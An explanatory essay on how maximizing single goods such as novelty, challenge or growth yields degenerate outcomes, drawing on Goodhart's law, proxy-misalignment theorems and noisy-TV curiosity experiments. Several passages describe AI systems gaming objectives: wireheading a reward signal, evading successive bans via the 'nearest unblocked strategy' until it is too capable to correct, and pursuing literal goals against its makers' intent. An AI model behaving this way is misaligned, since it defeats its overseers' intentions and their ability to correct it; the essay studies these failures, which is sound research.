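# How an optimizer can spoil novelty, challenge and growth, and what constraints might prevent it

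## What does it mean to optimize one ingredient of a good life?

To optimize one ingredient of a good life is to make one good thing, such as novelty, challenge or growth, as large as possible, and to treat everything else as a means to it or as irrelevant. People rarely live like this for long. Someone who loves new places still goes home to sleep, and a climber who wants a hard route does not want one that is certain to kill her. The question is more serious when the optimizer is far more capable and far more literal than a person. Two bodies of writing are relevant to it: the philosophy of well-being, which is about what makes a life go well for the person living it, and the study of how a powerful artificial intelligence (AI) might carry out a goal that its makers had stated badly.

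### The optimizer and its objective

An optimizer is a system that searches for whatever makes its objective, a quantity chosen by its makers, as large as possible. The makers often cannot express what they want in a form that a machine can count, so they use a proxy, which is a measurable stand-in. For example, no instrument measures happiness directly, so they might use a camera to count smiles instead.

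In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the name "perverse instantiation" for cases in which an AI fulfils its goal as stated but defeats the intention of the people who stated it. One of his examples is the goal of making people smile. John Danaher, retelling it for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, explains that the goal sounds harmless because human readers bring their own biases and filters to it and picture an AI that tells good jokes. An AI without those filters might paralyse everyone's facial muscles into a permanent smile.

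According to *Superintelligence 12*, Katja Grace's notes for a reading group on the book, Bostrom argues that an AI clever enough to do this may well understand what its programmers meant, but its goal is to produce smiles, and nothing in that goal requires it to do what they meant. Grace points out that the idea is as old as stories about genies and King Midas. But genies in fiction often twist a wish on purpose to teach the wisher a lesson, as a commenter on her notes observed, whereas an optimizer can go against the wisher's intent just by searching well.

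Bostrom's definition depends on the word "intention", but an engineer who asks a program for a lighter bridge hopes for a design she would never have thought of, so she can't have intended that design in any detail. An outcome therefore isn't defective just because it is surprising. A better test for goods like novelty and challenge is whether the outcome still contains whatever made the objective worth having. An outcome that scores very high but fails this test is a degenerate solution. The frozen smile is one, because people value smiles mostly as signs of amusement or affection, and a paralysed face doesn't show either.

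### Where the ingredients come from

Philosophers usually sort theories of well-being into three families. Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain, and desire theorists hold that it goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. Objective list theories name several goods. In Derek Parfit's 1984 definition, quoted in *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being*, certain things are good or bad for us whether or not we want them. *Defending the Objective List Theory of Well-Being* (Rice 2013) offers a sample list: loving relationships, meaningful knowledge, autonomy, achievement and pleasure. Rice holds that no underlying feature unites these goods, while others think one does, for instance that each good perfects human nature. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, any such list must be complete, so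 a critic can defeat it by pointing to one further thing that makes people better off. The entry also gives the standard complaint that these theories are elitist, since they tell people that something is good for them even if they neither want nor enjoy it. Some theorists answer with a hybrid theory, on which the listed goods benefit a person only when she enjoys or wants them.

The completeness of a list of what makes a life good matters more for an optimizer than for a philosopher. If a philosopher leaves out friendship, a colleague can correct the mistake later, but an optimizer working from the same list would give friendship no weight until someone corrected it.

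Novelty, challenge and growth do not appear by name on Rice's list, although achievement is close to challenge and knowledge is close to one kind of growth. They are prominent in a less academic source, the essays on "Fun Theory" that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, published between December 2008 and January 2009. The reference page *Fun Theory*, on the web forum LessWrong, describes it as the study of how to design for fun in a future society. Its questions include how much fun the universe holds and whether anyone could ever run out. Fun Theory was partly a response to critics of life extension, who often argue that a very long life would be boring, and to George Orwell's complaint that writers could never describe a heaven where an ordinary person would actively want to be. The page also warns against picking out one element of human preferences and advocating that it alone be maximized,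 which is a common mistake in talk about the future.

Yudkowsky condensed the series into *31 Laws of Fun* (2009). The third law is that making a video game easier does not always improve it, and the same is true of a life, so a designer of utopias should clear away low-quality drudgery to make room for high-quality challenge. The fourth is that life should contain novelty, meaning experiences that are new to a person and preferably teach her something. How much novelty she needs depends on how fast she generalizes, since a fast learner exhausts a given stock of experiences sooner. Several laws concern growth. People should get smarter, though only as fast as they can absorb the change (the fifth law), each person's life should keep getting better (the eighth), and living in a good future should make people stronger over time (the eleventh).

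Even in this short form, the laws interact. A person who gets smarter gets bored faster but can also take on problems she couldn't understand before, so greater intelligence both uses up novelty and replenishes it. The thirteenth law is that people should make their own destinies. It suggests putting effort into choosing good, stable rules at the start, the same for everyone, rather than into optimizing individual lives. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to give the list to a machine, because the list, taken literally, recommends challenge and novelty but advises against an optimizer that supplies them to each person directly.

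Yudkowsky wrote the laws for a "would-be author or futurist" who wants to imagine a world where people might want to live, not as a specification, and several of them are plainly advice about fiction. He left "the simultaneous solution of all these design requirements" as an exercise for the reader. He also called the list incomplete, noting that he had not happened to write about humour and that a world without laughter would be a sad one. He did not weight the laws or explain what makes the items good, which is the second thing that philosophers ask of a theory of well-being. The laws are one thoughtful person's judgments, argued for in essays and tested mostly against novels. That is enough to make challenge, novelty and improvement serious candidates for ingredients, but reading any single law as a target would be a mistake.

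### Dropping one value, keeping one value

Yudkowsky's best-known argument about incomplete lists concerns the reverse case, in which an optimizer leaves out one ingredient instead of pursuing only one. In *Value is Fragile* he imagines a mind that has almost all of human value but lacks boredom, the desire not to keep doing the same thing. Such a mind might find a single highly optimized experience and replay it until the end of time, and each replay would be excellent by every standard the mind still has. He also imagines a mind that has the right feelings but does not care whether they correspond to anything, so it enjoys a constant sense of discovery without discovering anything. A third mind makes real discoveries but has no conscious experience with which to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky is not sure such a mind is possible.

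These thought experiments remove one value and keep nearly all the others, whereas an optimizer told to maximize novelty, challenge or growth keeps that value and almost nothing else. The results can be almost opposite. A novelty maximizer would never replay the same experience forever, because it has the value that Yudkowsky's first mind lacks. Any failure would instead happen in a world where everything keeps changing.

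In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky claims that more than one human value is indispensable, meaning that its loss alone would make the future worthless. If he is right, any objective with a single ingredient leaves out at least one indispensable value. The essay supports the claim with vivid cases but little argument; Yudkowsky says that about three quarters of his earlier posts defend it, and that he will simply deliver the conclusion. Even if the claim is true, leaving a value out of the objective doesn't mean the outcome will lack it, because it can still arise as a side effect. Someone who set out only to have new experiences would probably also learn a good deal and make some friends. Whether such side effects survive when a powerful optimizer pursues the objective is a separate and harder problem.

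### Three routes to a high score

Suppose an optimizer has to increase some ingredient of a person's life. Its score is *m*(*w*, *p*), where *w* is the state of the world, *p* is the state of the person, and *m* is the measurement that turns these into a number. The optimizer can therefore raise its score by changing the world, the person, or the measurement. Neither Bostrom nor Yudkowsky divides the cases this way, and the borders are not sharp (people and instruments are both parts of the world), but the division helps show which failures a given safeguard would not prevent.

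Most people who ask for more novelty or challenge want something in the world to change. The optimizer might commission new music or find a chess opponent of the right strength. But it might also flash an endless series of unfamiliar patterns on the walls, so changing the world has degenerate solutions too.

Changing the person means altering their mind while leaving their surroundings alone. Education and practice do this gently. Yudkowsky took an extreme example from Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994). One of its main characters, Peer, is a Copy, a simulated human "who persistently rewrites who he is", as Jo Walton puts it in Reactor's *To trace impunity* (2008). In the passage that Yudkowsky quotes in *Complex Novelty* (2008), Peer has altered himself to love carving table legs. He has made 162,329 of them and can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching two hundred thousand.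 Before this he contributed new results to group theory, wrote over three hundred comic operas, and spent sixty-seven years on the structure and biochemistry of the brain. His exoself, a program that adjusts his mind from outside, imposes a new vocation on him at random intervals.

Yudkowsky found this "utterly horrifying". He objects that carving another table leg teaches Peer nothing new, and that a mind free to edit its own pleasures might as well make itself enthralled by tic-tac-toe. He jokingly suggests that Peer could make himself so stupid, and so bad at generalizing, that every table leg would be a new and exciting challenge. An optimizer might do something similar if it had to make someone's days more novel or difficult and changing the person were easier than changing their circumstances.

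One commenter on *Complex Novelty* defended Peer by objecting that he had not run out of better things to do, since his exoself picks his vocations at random and table legs happened to come up after some grander ones. That seems right about the plot, and it makes the case odder, because Peer scores very well when measured by the variety of his careers. Another commenter asked for some respect for the plain human pleasure of doing things without an educational excuse. Bostrom later made a related point in *Deep Utopia* (2024), his book about life after all practical problems have been solved. In a passage quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, he suggests that Shakespeare may stop being interesting after some decades of study, while the 162,330th cup of tea may be worth as much as one drunk a century before. That number is one more than Peer's tally, probably deliberately, since The Spectator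 Australia lists Egan among the authors who make guest appearances in the book.

The tea defence works for enjoyment, which renews itself, but it is much weaker for novelty or challenge. If Peer's exoself had been optimizing for a challenging life, a fascination with table legs would have made him feel absorbed without the difficulty that normally accompanies that feeling.

Whether Peer's life is a bad one depends partly on the theory of well-being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar case from John Rawls, in which a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options develops an overriding desire to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. Some philosophers accept that grass-counting is then the best life for her. They could say the same of Peer, who is getting just what he wants. An objective list theorist would answer that his life lacks knowledge and achievement,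 however contented he is. But Peer, unlike the mathematician, installed his desire himself. An optimizer that is allowed to install desires can satisfy a desire theory of well-being just by making people want whatever is easiest to provide.

Changing the measurement alters the number but leaves the world and the person as they were. Grace's notes describe the standard version, wireheading, in which an AI with the goal of maximizing a reward signal manipulates the signal directly. Grace observes that animals mostly have to do something in the outside world to reach a rewarding inner state, while an AI with enough access to its own workings could skip that step. An optimizer that reads a person's level of challenge from a strain sensor could feed the sensor a higher reading. Astral Codex Ten also uses "wireheading" for the direct production of bliss in human brains, which is a change to the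 person. In the smile example, paralysing people's faces achieves the goal by changing their bodies if the goal was smiles, but it corrupts the measurement if the goal was happiness and smiles were the proxy.

A constraint is a condition that designers add to an objective, or to the optimizer, to exclude degenerate solutions. A constraint that excludes one such solution can still allow others. The twenty-third of the *31 Laws of Fun*, for example, is to try changing the environment before changing minds, and to prefer small mental changes to large ones. A rule like that would exclude Peer's self-editing but not the patterns on the walls. A commenter on the laws proposed listing only what a good world should exclude, since listing everything it should include would take forever and the list of exclusions is presumably much shorter. Another replied that this was a false dichotomy, because one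 could specify a procedure that takes anything and returns a verdict on it. Both proposals assume that somebody can say what is wrong with the bad cases, and the bad cases differ for novelty, challenge and growth.

An optimizer told to maximize novelty could fill a life with random noise, because one burst of static almost never repeats another. If told to maximize challenge, it could manufacture suffering, since obstacles are easy to produce and an objective that counts only difficulty doesn't measure whether the person gains anything by facing them. Growth has no natural stopping point, so an optimizer that pursues it could keep expanding indefinitely, long after the expansion stopped doing anyone any good.

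## Why does maximizing one good thing destroy the others?

In ordinary lives, good things such as novelty, knowledge and friendship often occur together. Whether they still do when a powerful optimizer maximizes novelty depends partly on whether a very high novelty score still reflects real novelty, and partly on whether producing novelty uses up resources required for the other goods.

### A proxy at its extreme

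In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. The name "Goodhart's law" now covers several different failures, which *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts into four kinds. In the simplest, regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the goal plus a random error, so whatever scores highest probably owes part of its score to a lucky error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players by height alone. The tallest candidate probably isn't the best player, but he is probably better than one picked at random.

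Extremal Goodhart can be much worse. It happens when the search for a high score leads to conditions unlike those in which anyone observed the proxy and the goal together. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen. The proxy may rest on too simple a model. For example, someone might fit a straight line because the true curve is nearly straight over the available data, then select points far outside that data, where the curve bends. Or the relationship between proxy and goal may change past some boundary, which they call a change in regime. Wind speed, for example, varies with height in one way near the ground and in another above the atmospheric boundary layer, so a rule that is correct at low altitudes fails higher up.

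Both problems could arise with novelty. Nobody has lived a life in which no moment resembles an earlier one, so any estimate of how good such a life would be is an extrapolation from lives with far less novelty. There may well be a change in regime too, because if new experiences arrive fast enough, a person can't remember or think about any of them and loses whatever made a trip abroad worthwhile. *Embedded Agency* notes that such sharp changes make extremal Goodhart harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart.

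A proxy can stop working without doing damage. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that which form occurs depends on the tail of the distribution of discrepancies between the measure and the goal. Harm is more likely when the tail is long, meaning that very large discrepancies are not especially rare. So to predict damage from maximizing novelty, we need to show what would cause the damage, not just that more novelty would eventually stop helping.

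### Goods that share a budget

One source of damage is competition for shared resources. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a human who can change the world only through a robot. The world's state is a list of *L* numbers, called attributes, each measuring something she cares about. Her utility *U* rises whenever any attribute rises. Every attribute uses some of a shared resource, so they can't all rise without limit, and each has a minimum value. She gives the robot a proxy for *U* that includes only *J* of the *L* attributes (*J* < *L*), and the robot raises the proxy as far as the resource allows.

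Their first theorem is that if this process settles down, every unmentioned attribute ends up at its floor. To see why, suppose the robot has stopped while some unmentioned attribute is still above its floor. It could lower that attribute slightly and spend the freed resource on an attribute the proxy mentions. The proxy would then rise, so the robot hadn't reached the maximum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this result unsurprising. It need not be a disaster, since some floors may be comfortable.

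The second theorem gives conditions under which optimizing a proxy can drive utility down to any level *u*, however low. For every *u*, the set of states that are both possible and worth at least *u* to the human must be compact. Loosely, this means that if you change the world far enough in any direction, you reach something either impossible or undesirable. Then, for any continuous proxy that rises with each attribute it includes, every omitted attribute has a threshold for each *u*. If the omitted attribute's floor lies below that threshold, full optimization of the proxy eventually brings utility down to *u* or lower. (If the proxy has no steady limit, the guarantee is only that utility keeps falling back to that level.) Conversely, when the set isn't compact for some *u*, the robot can maximize some proxy while utility keeps returning to *u* or above.

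One example of the model is a content feed whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the variety of content and the well-being of the community. They include only revenue and engagement in the proxy because the other two are harder to measure. As the system optimizes the proxy, the designers' utility rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly. The same happens when the proxy contains any other two of the four attributes.

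### Sixteen waking hours

A smaller example shows how much the result depends on the way goods combine. A person has 16 waking hours to divide among novelty, challenge, company and rest, and her day is planned by an optimizer that counts only hours of novelty. The value of the day could be the sum of the square roots of the four amounts, so that each extra hour of a good adds less than the one before, or it could be the four amounts multiplied together. The table shows what happens as the optimizer moves her from a day with too little novelty to a day with nothing else.

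| Hours of novelty | Hours of each other good | Sum of square roots | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 7.71 | 125 |
| 4 | 4 | 8.00 | 256 |
| 7 | 3 | 7.84 | 189 |
| 10 | 2 | 7.40 | 80 |
| 13 | 1 | 6.61 | 13 |
| 16 | 0 | 4.00 | 0 |

On both measures the optimizer starts by helping, so someone who watched it only while novelty rose from one hour to four would conclude that novelty was an excellent proxy. After that, the two measures fall at different rates. With square roots, the day keeps most of its value until very late, and the last three hours added to novelty reduce it more than the previous nine. With the product, about 95% of the value is gone by the time novelty reaches 13 hours.

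A third possibility is that the value is the sum of the hours. It is then 16 however the person spends her day, and the optimizer does no harm. The compactness condition fails here because one good can replace another forever at the same rate. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the term "sensitivity" for how much utility an attribute adds per unit of resource it consumes. Roughly, the optimizer does harm when an attribute's sensitivity falls as the attribute grows. At the even split under the square-root measure, one more hour of any good would add value at the same rate, 0.25 per hour, so no exchange can improve the day. At 13 hours of novelty, the rate for novelty has dropped to about 0.14, while the rate for each of the other goods has risen to 0.5.

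Some goods seem to replace each other, as when a quiet person happily gives up some company for rest. But if certain values are indispensable, as Yudkowsky claims, they behave like factors in a product, where a single zero makes the whole product zero. No experiment settles which formula best describes a real life, and the answer probably differs between goods and between people. One possible remedy is to have the optimizer maximize the product itself, though that has its own difficulties.

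### Which assumptions fit a human life?

The theorem's condition about the floor is the easiest to question. Hours of company can't fall below zero, so under the square-root measure the worst day still has half the value of the best one, and the theorem's arbitrarily bad outcome can't happen. Other attributes have much lower floors. If freedom from pain is one of them, an optimizer could reduce it a very long way before reaching any natural limit, so this condition is more worrying for challenge than for novelty.

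The model also assumes that more of an attribute is always better. That is doubtful for all four goods in the example, since people tire of company and get restless with too much rest. The product measure also violates the assumption, because another hour of novelty adds nothing when company is at zero. These exceptions don't make maximizing safer, since a novelty maximizer does more damage than the model predicts if novelty becomes unpleasant beyond a certain amount.

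A better objection is that the goods in a life help to produce one another. The proof of the first theorem assumes that the robot can gain something for the proxy whenever it lowers an unmentioned attribute, which often fails with people. An exhausted person takes in less of what is new, so an optimizer that took away all her rest would lower its own score. Two friends exploring a strange city get novelty and company in the same hour. Other goods can therefore survive, but only in the amount that serves the objective. The optimizer would give her the amount of rest that maximizes novelty, which may be less than she needs for anything else. It would also have a reason to look for a drug that keeps her alert without rest. A more capable optimizer can find more such substitutes, so the protection weakens as the optimizer becomes more capable and people need it more.

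The human in the model never changes the proxy either, whereas real people usually notice when things are going badly. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examine what happens when she can change it. If the robot might waste resources, the best result she can guarantee is no gain, which she gets by switching it off at once. If the robot is efficient, meaning that it lowers an unmentioned attribute only to raise a mentioned one, she can guarantee steady improvement, provided that she keeps naming the attributes to which her utility is most sensitive at that moment and the robot acts slowly compared with her reactions. They also show that a robot able to hold every unmentioned attribute at its starting level would do no harm. Both approaches help, but someone has to know which goods matter most at the moment, or which goods the robot must leave alone. They acknowledge that it is hard to avoid affecting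 a large and unknown set of attributes.

### How close does an objective have to come?

An objective that names only novelty predictably goes wrong because it omits nearly everything people value. In *Value fragility and AI takeover*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) examines a more ambitious claim about objectives that are nearly right. He uses "value fragility" to mean that slightly different value systems tend to lead in importantly different directions under extreme optimization.

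In an earlier essay, *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith reconstructs the argument for this claim from extremal Goodhart. Suppose a slightly wrong utility function and the true one agree fairly well over a small set of options. Extreme optimization searches a far larger set, where the two no longer agree. The highest possible score on the wrong function is then no evidence of an outcome's true value, so the outcome's expected value is that of one picked at random. Since a random arrangement of matter contains almost nothing that people care about, the expected result is close to worthless.

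Carlsmith does not think this argument is airtight, because its defenders would have to say much more about when and why the agreement breaks down. He also points out that the argument has no obvious limit and seems to apply to humans too, since their values differ from one another's. He quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to train lines that share a track for several stops and then end in opposite parts of the region. Taken far enough, the argument implies that each person's ideal future would be worthless to everyone else, and perhaps to the same person after she had read a book that changed her a little. Carlsmith thinks many people would create a far better future than that. If he is right, some differences in values don't make the future worthless even after a great deal of optimization, and it would help to know which ones.

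He also doubts that arguments for fragility should rely so heavily on an AI that cares only about paperclips, since that goal is more than slightly different from human values. If an AI tried to be helpful and honest but had slightly distorted ideas of what those words mean, the difference might matter only under much more extreme optimization. The strength of a claim about catastrophe also depends on how one defines the word. *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic* counts an objective as partially catastrophic only if every optimizer pursuing it eventually pushes expected human value below some point and keeps it there as optimizing power grows. This is a strong requirement, since different optimizers could produce quite different outcomes from the same objective.

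We can predict that a pure novelty maximizer will cause trouble without assuming that value is fragile. Fragility matters once designers try to repair the objective, because it determines how good the repair must be. If value is very fragile, a constraint that excludes most degenerate solutions accomplishes little.

### Why the search ends at an edge

In the argument that Carlsmith reconstructs, the outcome of extreme optimization is practically random. Yudkowsky expects something more systematic, which he calls edge instantiation. His Arbital article *Edge instantiation* presents the hypothesis that, for most objectives people might write down, the highest-scoring solution lies at an extreme edge of the possibilities and looks very strange to the people who wrote the objective.

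Yudkowsky's main example starts from Bill Hibbard's proposal to train an AI to recognize pictures of smiling people and then have it produce smiles. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would fill the universe with molecular smiley faces. The objective rewards the number of smiles regardless of their size, so the AI would get the most from a given amount of matter by making each smile as small as possible. He credits the general point to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who observed that maximizing some aspects of a solution tends to set the unconstrained aspects to extreme values.

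In the 16-hour example, the novelty maximizer at least delivered 16 hours of novelty. Suppose its objective counts new experiences instead of hours. Because the length of each experience is then unconstrained, the optimizer scores best by providing the shortest experiences that still count, perhaps thousands of glimpses a minute. This eliminates the other goods and leaves little of the novelty it was supposed to provide.

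### Forbidding one bad solution at a time

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* explains that forbidding a bad solution may not work, because an optimizer that loses its best option moves to the most similar one still allowed. Its example is an AI whose goal is human happiness. At first the AI tells jokes and helps people take out the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin, so its programmers add a penalty for that. It switches to cocaine, so they penalize every drug on the schedule of prohibited substances, and it starts research on a new drug that isn't listed. After a broader ban on drugging people, it considers paying humans to administer the heroin, and later an advertising campaign to get people to take it voluntarily. Eventually it thinks of altering people's brains to produce their own opiates, and by then it is too capable for the programmers to correct.

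The same would happen with an optimizer that flashed unfamiliar patterns on the walls to maximize novelty. If its designers banned the patterns, it could play unfamiliar sequences of tones. If they banned those too, it could release unfamiliar smells, and the list of bans would keep growing.

The argument requires that the AI searches for whatever meets its criterion, that the domain is too rich for anyone to survey, and that nobody can state exactly what is valuable. In noughts and crosses, a ban on the centre square works because a programmer can check that no other square plays the same role. Chess is too complicated to survey, but a chess program has an exact definition of winning, so its programmers don't have to keep patching its criterion for a good position. Human lives seem to meet all three conditions. There is also some evidence from human conduct. When lawmakers ban a profitable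 practice, the businesses that used it often switch to a very similar one that is just within the letter of the law.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, agreed with Yudkowsky in the comments that adding ad hoc penalties to a maximizer "looks totally doomed". But he took this as a reason not to build systems that maximize an explicitly defined goal, and he expected reasonable developers to avoid them. Yudkowsky replied that the alternative designs would probably also maximize something at some stage, once somebody worked out the details. They disagree about which systems people will build, and those who think that trained models learn human values well enough without a written definition take a position close to Christiano's.

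Yudkowsky suggests replacing the growing list of prohibitions with a list of approved strategies. This is safer, but it works poorly for novelty, because nobody would have thought to approve many of the best new experiences.

### A test for constraints

Designers could also repair a novelty objective by requiring the goods it had destroyed, such as two hours of company a day. That rule may be sensible, but it comes from the value of friendship, not novelty. Like the ban on wall patterns, it adds one item to the list, and the optimizer then exploits whatever the list still omits.

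A constraint is more than another list item if it follows from what made the ingredient good and also excludes bad cases that nobody had named. To check for unnamed cases, designers fix the wording of the constraint and then look for bad solutions they had not considered, much as a statistician tests a model on data kept out of the fitting. An order to do nothing would pass this check because it excludes every bad solution, but it doesn't follow from anything that is good about novelty. Requiring "only novelty that is good for the person" does follow from what people want, but the optimizer couldn't apply it without already knowing which novelty is good.

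Yudkowsky's fourth law of fun suggests that new experiences are good for people because they teach them something. If so, a designer could require that the person learn from what the optimizer shows her. This would exclude both random patterns and random tones if neither teaches her anything, even if the designer had thought only of the patterns.

Passing the test does not prove that a constraint is safe, because a capable optimizer will examine many more cases than its designers can. The first half of the test also depends on knowing what makes novelty good, and philosophers disagree about that. A constraint that passes may still leave the person with no company or rest, because what makes novelty good for her has little to do with how much company or rest she needs.

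## If novelty is the goal, what rules out random noise?

Designers need a learning requirement only if pursuing novelty alone leads an optimizer to noise. It does under the most common mathematical measure of novelty, and researchers have observed this in software agents in small simulated worlds.

### Why coin flips maximize surprise

Information theory defines the surprise of an event as the negative logarithm of the probability *p* that an observer gave it:

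surprise = −log₂ *p*

Surprise can be measured in bits. An event that an observer was certain would happen carries 0 bits, heads on a fair coin carries 1, and an event she gave a 1 in 1,024 chance carries 10. This looks like a reasonable measure of novelty, since people come to expect what they have seen many times.

An optimizer that maximizes average surprise will favor random noise. Rare events are surprising, but they happen too seldom to maximize the average. A coin that lands tails one time in ten gives 3.32 bits of surprise on tails but only 0.15 on heads, for an average of 0.47. A fair coin averages 1 bit, the most any coin can give an observer who knows its odds. With *n* possible outcomes, the average peaks at log₂ *n*, when all are equally likely. So the optimizer does best with as many outcomes as possible and no pattern among them. A screen of 1,000 black-or-white pixels, each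 set by its own coin flip, gives 1,000 bits per frame. A film on the same screen gives far fewer, because the viewer can guess most of each frame from the one before.

Someone with false beliefs can be even more surprised for a while, for instance if she is confident that a coin will land heads, but experience corrects her. Coin flips continue to score high for surprise even after she has learned everything there is to know about them.

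### An agent in front of a noisy television

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and comes to repeat the ones that earn reward. The reward was surprise. Each agent had a model that predicted what it would observe next, and it earned more when the model had given the actual observation a low probability. (In practice they used the squared prediction error.)

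Across 54 environments, most of them video games, agents rewarded only for surprise often played well. One version collected more points than a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games, and another reached 11 different levels of *Super Mario Bros.* The agents avoided dying because death returned them to the start of the game, which they could already predict. Surprise was a good proxy for progress in these games, perhaps because, as Burda and colleagues suggest, designers lay out their worlds so that a curious player advances.

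They also built a maze of nine rooms. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and earned 1 point for reaching the goal. It never found the goal without a curiosity reward, but with one it typically learned to get there every time. They then added a television to the maze, along with an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents learned to reach the goal consistently after enough training. A better predictor would not solve this, because even with a perfect model of a random event, the agent still receives an average reward equal to the event's entropy (its average surprise).

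*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) measures the distraction more directly. In a small grid world with a noisy-television room, an agent with a bonus for unfamiliar states spent roughly two to four times as long in that room as an agent trained to pursue a goal. The noise cut the bonus-driven agent's success rate by about 11%, compared with 8% for the goal-trained agent. Yet the bonus-driven agent visited 91% of the 371 possible states, compared with 36% for the other, so ranking the two by how many new states they had seen would put the more distracted agent first.

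### Rewarding progress instead of surprise

In *Driven by Compression Progress*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2008) compares an agent that sits in the dark with one that watches white noise. The agent in the dark can soon predict everything it will see, while the other never learns to predict the noise. Both are bored because neither can get better at predicting, so he proposes rewarding agents for that improvement.

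Let *h* be everything the observer has seen so far, and let *C*(*p*, *h*) be the length in bits of a program *p* that reproduces *h*. When learning replaces an old program with a new one, the reward is

reward = *C*(*p*_old, *h*) − *C*(*p*_new, *h*)

Both programs have to reproduce the same history, so new data brings no reward until the observer finds a shorter way to describe it. Memorizing random noise brings no reward either, because a program that stores the noise is as long as the noise itself.

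The table applies the formula to three strings of 1,000 bits. The observer already knows about repetition. A rule that takes 30 bits to state generates the third string from a 70-bit starting number, but the observer doesn't know the rule yet.

| String | Bits before learning | Bits after learning | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | about 20 | about 20 | 0 |
| Coin flips | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
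| Hidden pattern | 1,000 | about 100 | about 900 |

Only the third string earns a reward. Coin flips could produce a pattern, but fewer than one in a thousand strings of this length has a description more than ten bits shorter than itself, because there are far fewer short descriptions than strings. The third string earns its reward only once, because after she has found the rule it is as dull as the zeros. The optimizer must then find her something else, unless it can erase her memory.

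Schmidhuber reserves the word "discovery" for unusually large gains in compression. Newton's law of gravity is an example, because it is short and shortens the description of countless falling objects. He also uses compression progress to explain music, beauty and jokes. This is mostly a hypothesis about people, and he proposes experiments to test whether they enjoy things most when their predictions are improving fastest.

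### Do agents rewarded for learning escape the noise?

They do better, but the details of the reward matter a lot. In *Curiosity-Critic*, Bhaskara and Wang (2026) used a 30-by-30 grid. Each cell in one half always showed the same pattern of 200 black-or-white pixels, while each cell in the other half showed new random pixels on every visit. An agent wandered for 35,000 steps and trained a predictor on what it saw. The score was the predictor's final error on the fixed, learnable half, averaged over five runs.

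| What the agent's reward measured | Final error |
|---|---|
| Surprise (raw prediction error) | 7.11 |
| Improvement after a single update | 2.94 |
| Nothing (random movement) | 2.35 |
| Error above a learned estimate of the noise | 1.86 |
| Error above the true noise level | 1.74 |

A predictor that guesses mid-gray for every pixel would have an error of about 7.07. So the agent that sought surprise ended up knowing essentially nothing about the learnable half, which it had stopped visiting within the first few thousand steps.

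The reward for improvement after a single update is the closest to Schmidhuber's idea, and it did worse than wandering at random. Bhaskara and Wang attribute this to measuring progress from one noisy sample at a time. Another cause may be that a predictor that has just adjusted to one frame of static will do slightly better on that same frame, which looks like progress. Schmidhuber's formula avoids this by penalizing the length of the program, which the one-update reward doesn't do.

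Their own method trains a second network to estimate the error that will remain after learning is complete, and rewards the agent only for error above that level. The estimate came within 5% of the true noise level by step 400. The agent spent 70.9% of its last 5,000 steps in the learnable half, compared with 42.6% for random movement.

Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, take a similar approach, comparing the predictor's current error with a second network's estimate of the previous version's error. They cite a 2021 finding that people also monitor their own learning progress as they explore. In one test, a simulated car could take an action that replaced its observations with random numbers. This cut the share of possible states that their agent explored by 12.4%, from 76.5% to 67.0%, while the shares for six other methods fell by between 33.1% and 85.9%. But four of those six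 explored more than their agent in the version without noise, so the method that makes it robust may also make it explore less when there is no noise. Hou and colleagues still describe robust exploration around noisy televisions as an open problem.

All these worlds are small, and the experimenters added the noise themselves. They could also read an agent's prediction error directly from its model. No instrument measures how many bits a person needs to describe her life, so a designer who wanted to reward her learning would have to rely on tests and questions, which are again proxies for learning.

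### Novel and learnable to whom?

Schmidhuber's formula scores one step of learning at a time. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define a property of a whole sequence of things, which they call artifacts. A system is open-ended for an observer if its artifacts are both novel and learnable to her. Let ℓ(*t*, *T*) be her expected error when she predicts artifact number *T* after seeing the first *t*. The two conditions are:

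- **Novel:** for every *t* and every *T* > *t*, some later artifact *T*′ has ℓ(*t*, *T*′) > ℓ(*t*, *T*).
- **Learnable:** whenever *t* < *t*′ < *T*, ℓ(*t*′, *T*) < ℓ(*t*, *T*).

In words, there is always a later artifact that is harder to predict, and each artifact she sees makes all the later ones easier to predict. Ordinary static fails the first condition because, once she has learned that every pixel is a coin flip, no frame is harder to predict than any other. A television that keeps jumping to new, arbitrary kinds of pattern fails the second, because the patterns she has already seen don't help her predict the next one.

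Whether something is new, and whether it can be learned from, depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. A mouse would find the designs new but learn nothing from them, an engineering student would find them new and learn from them, and a superintelligent alien might understand them at once and find nothing new. The observer's memory also matters, because someone who reads increasingly hard encyclopedia articles will eventually forget the early ones and then stop understanding the later ones.

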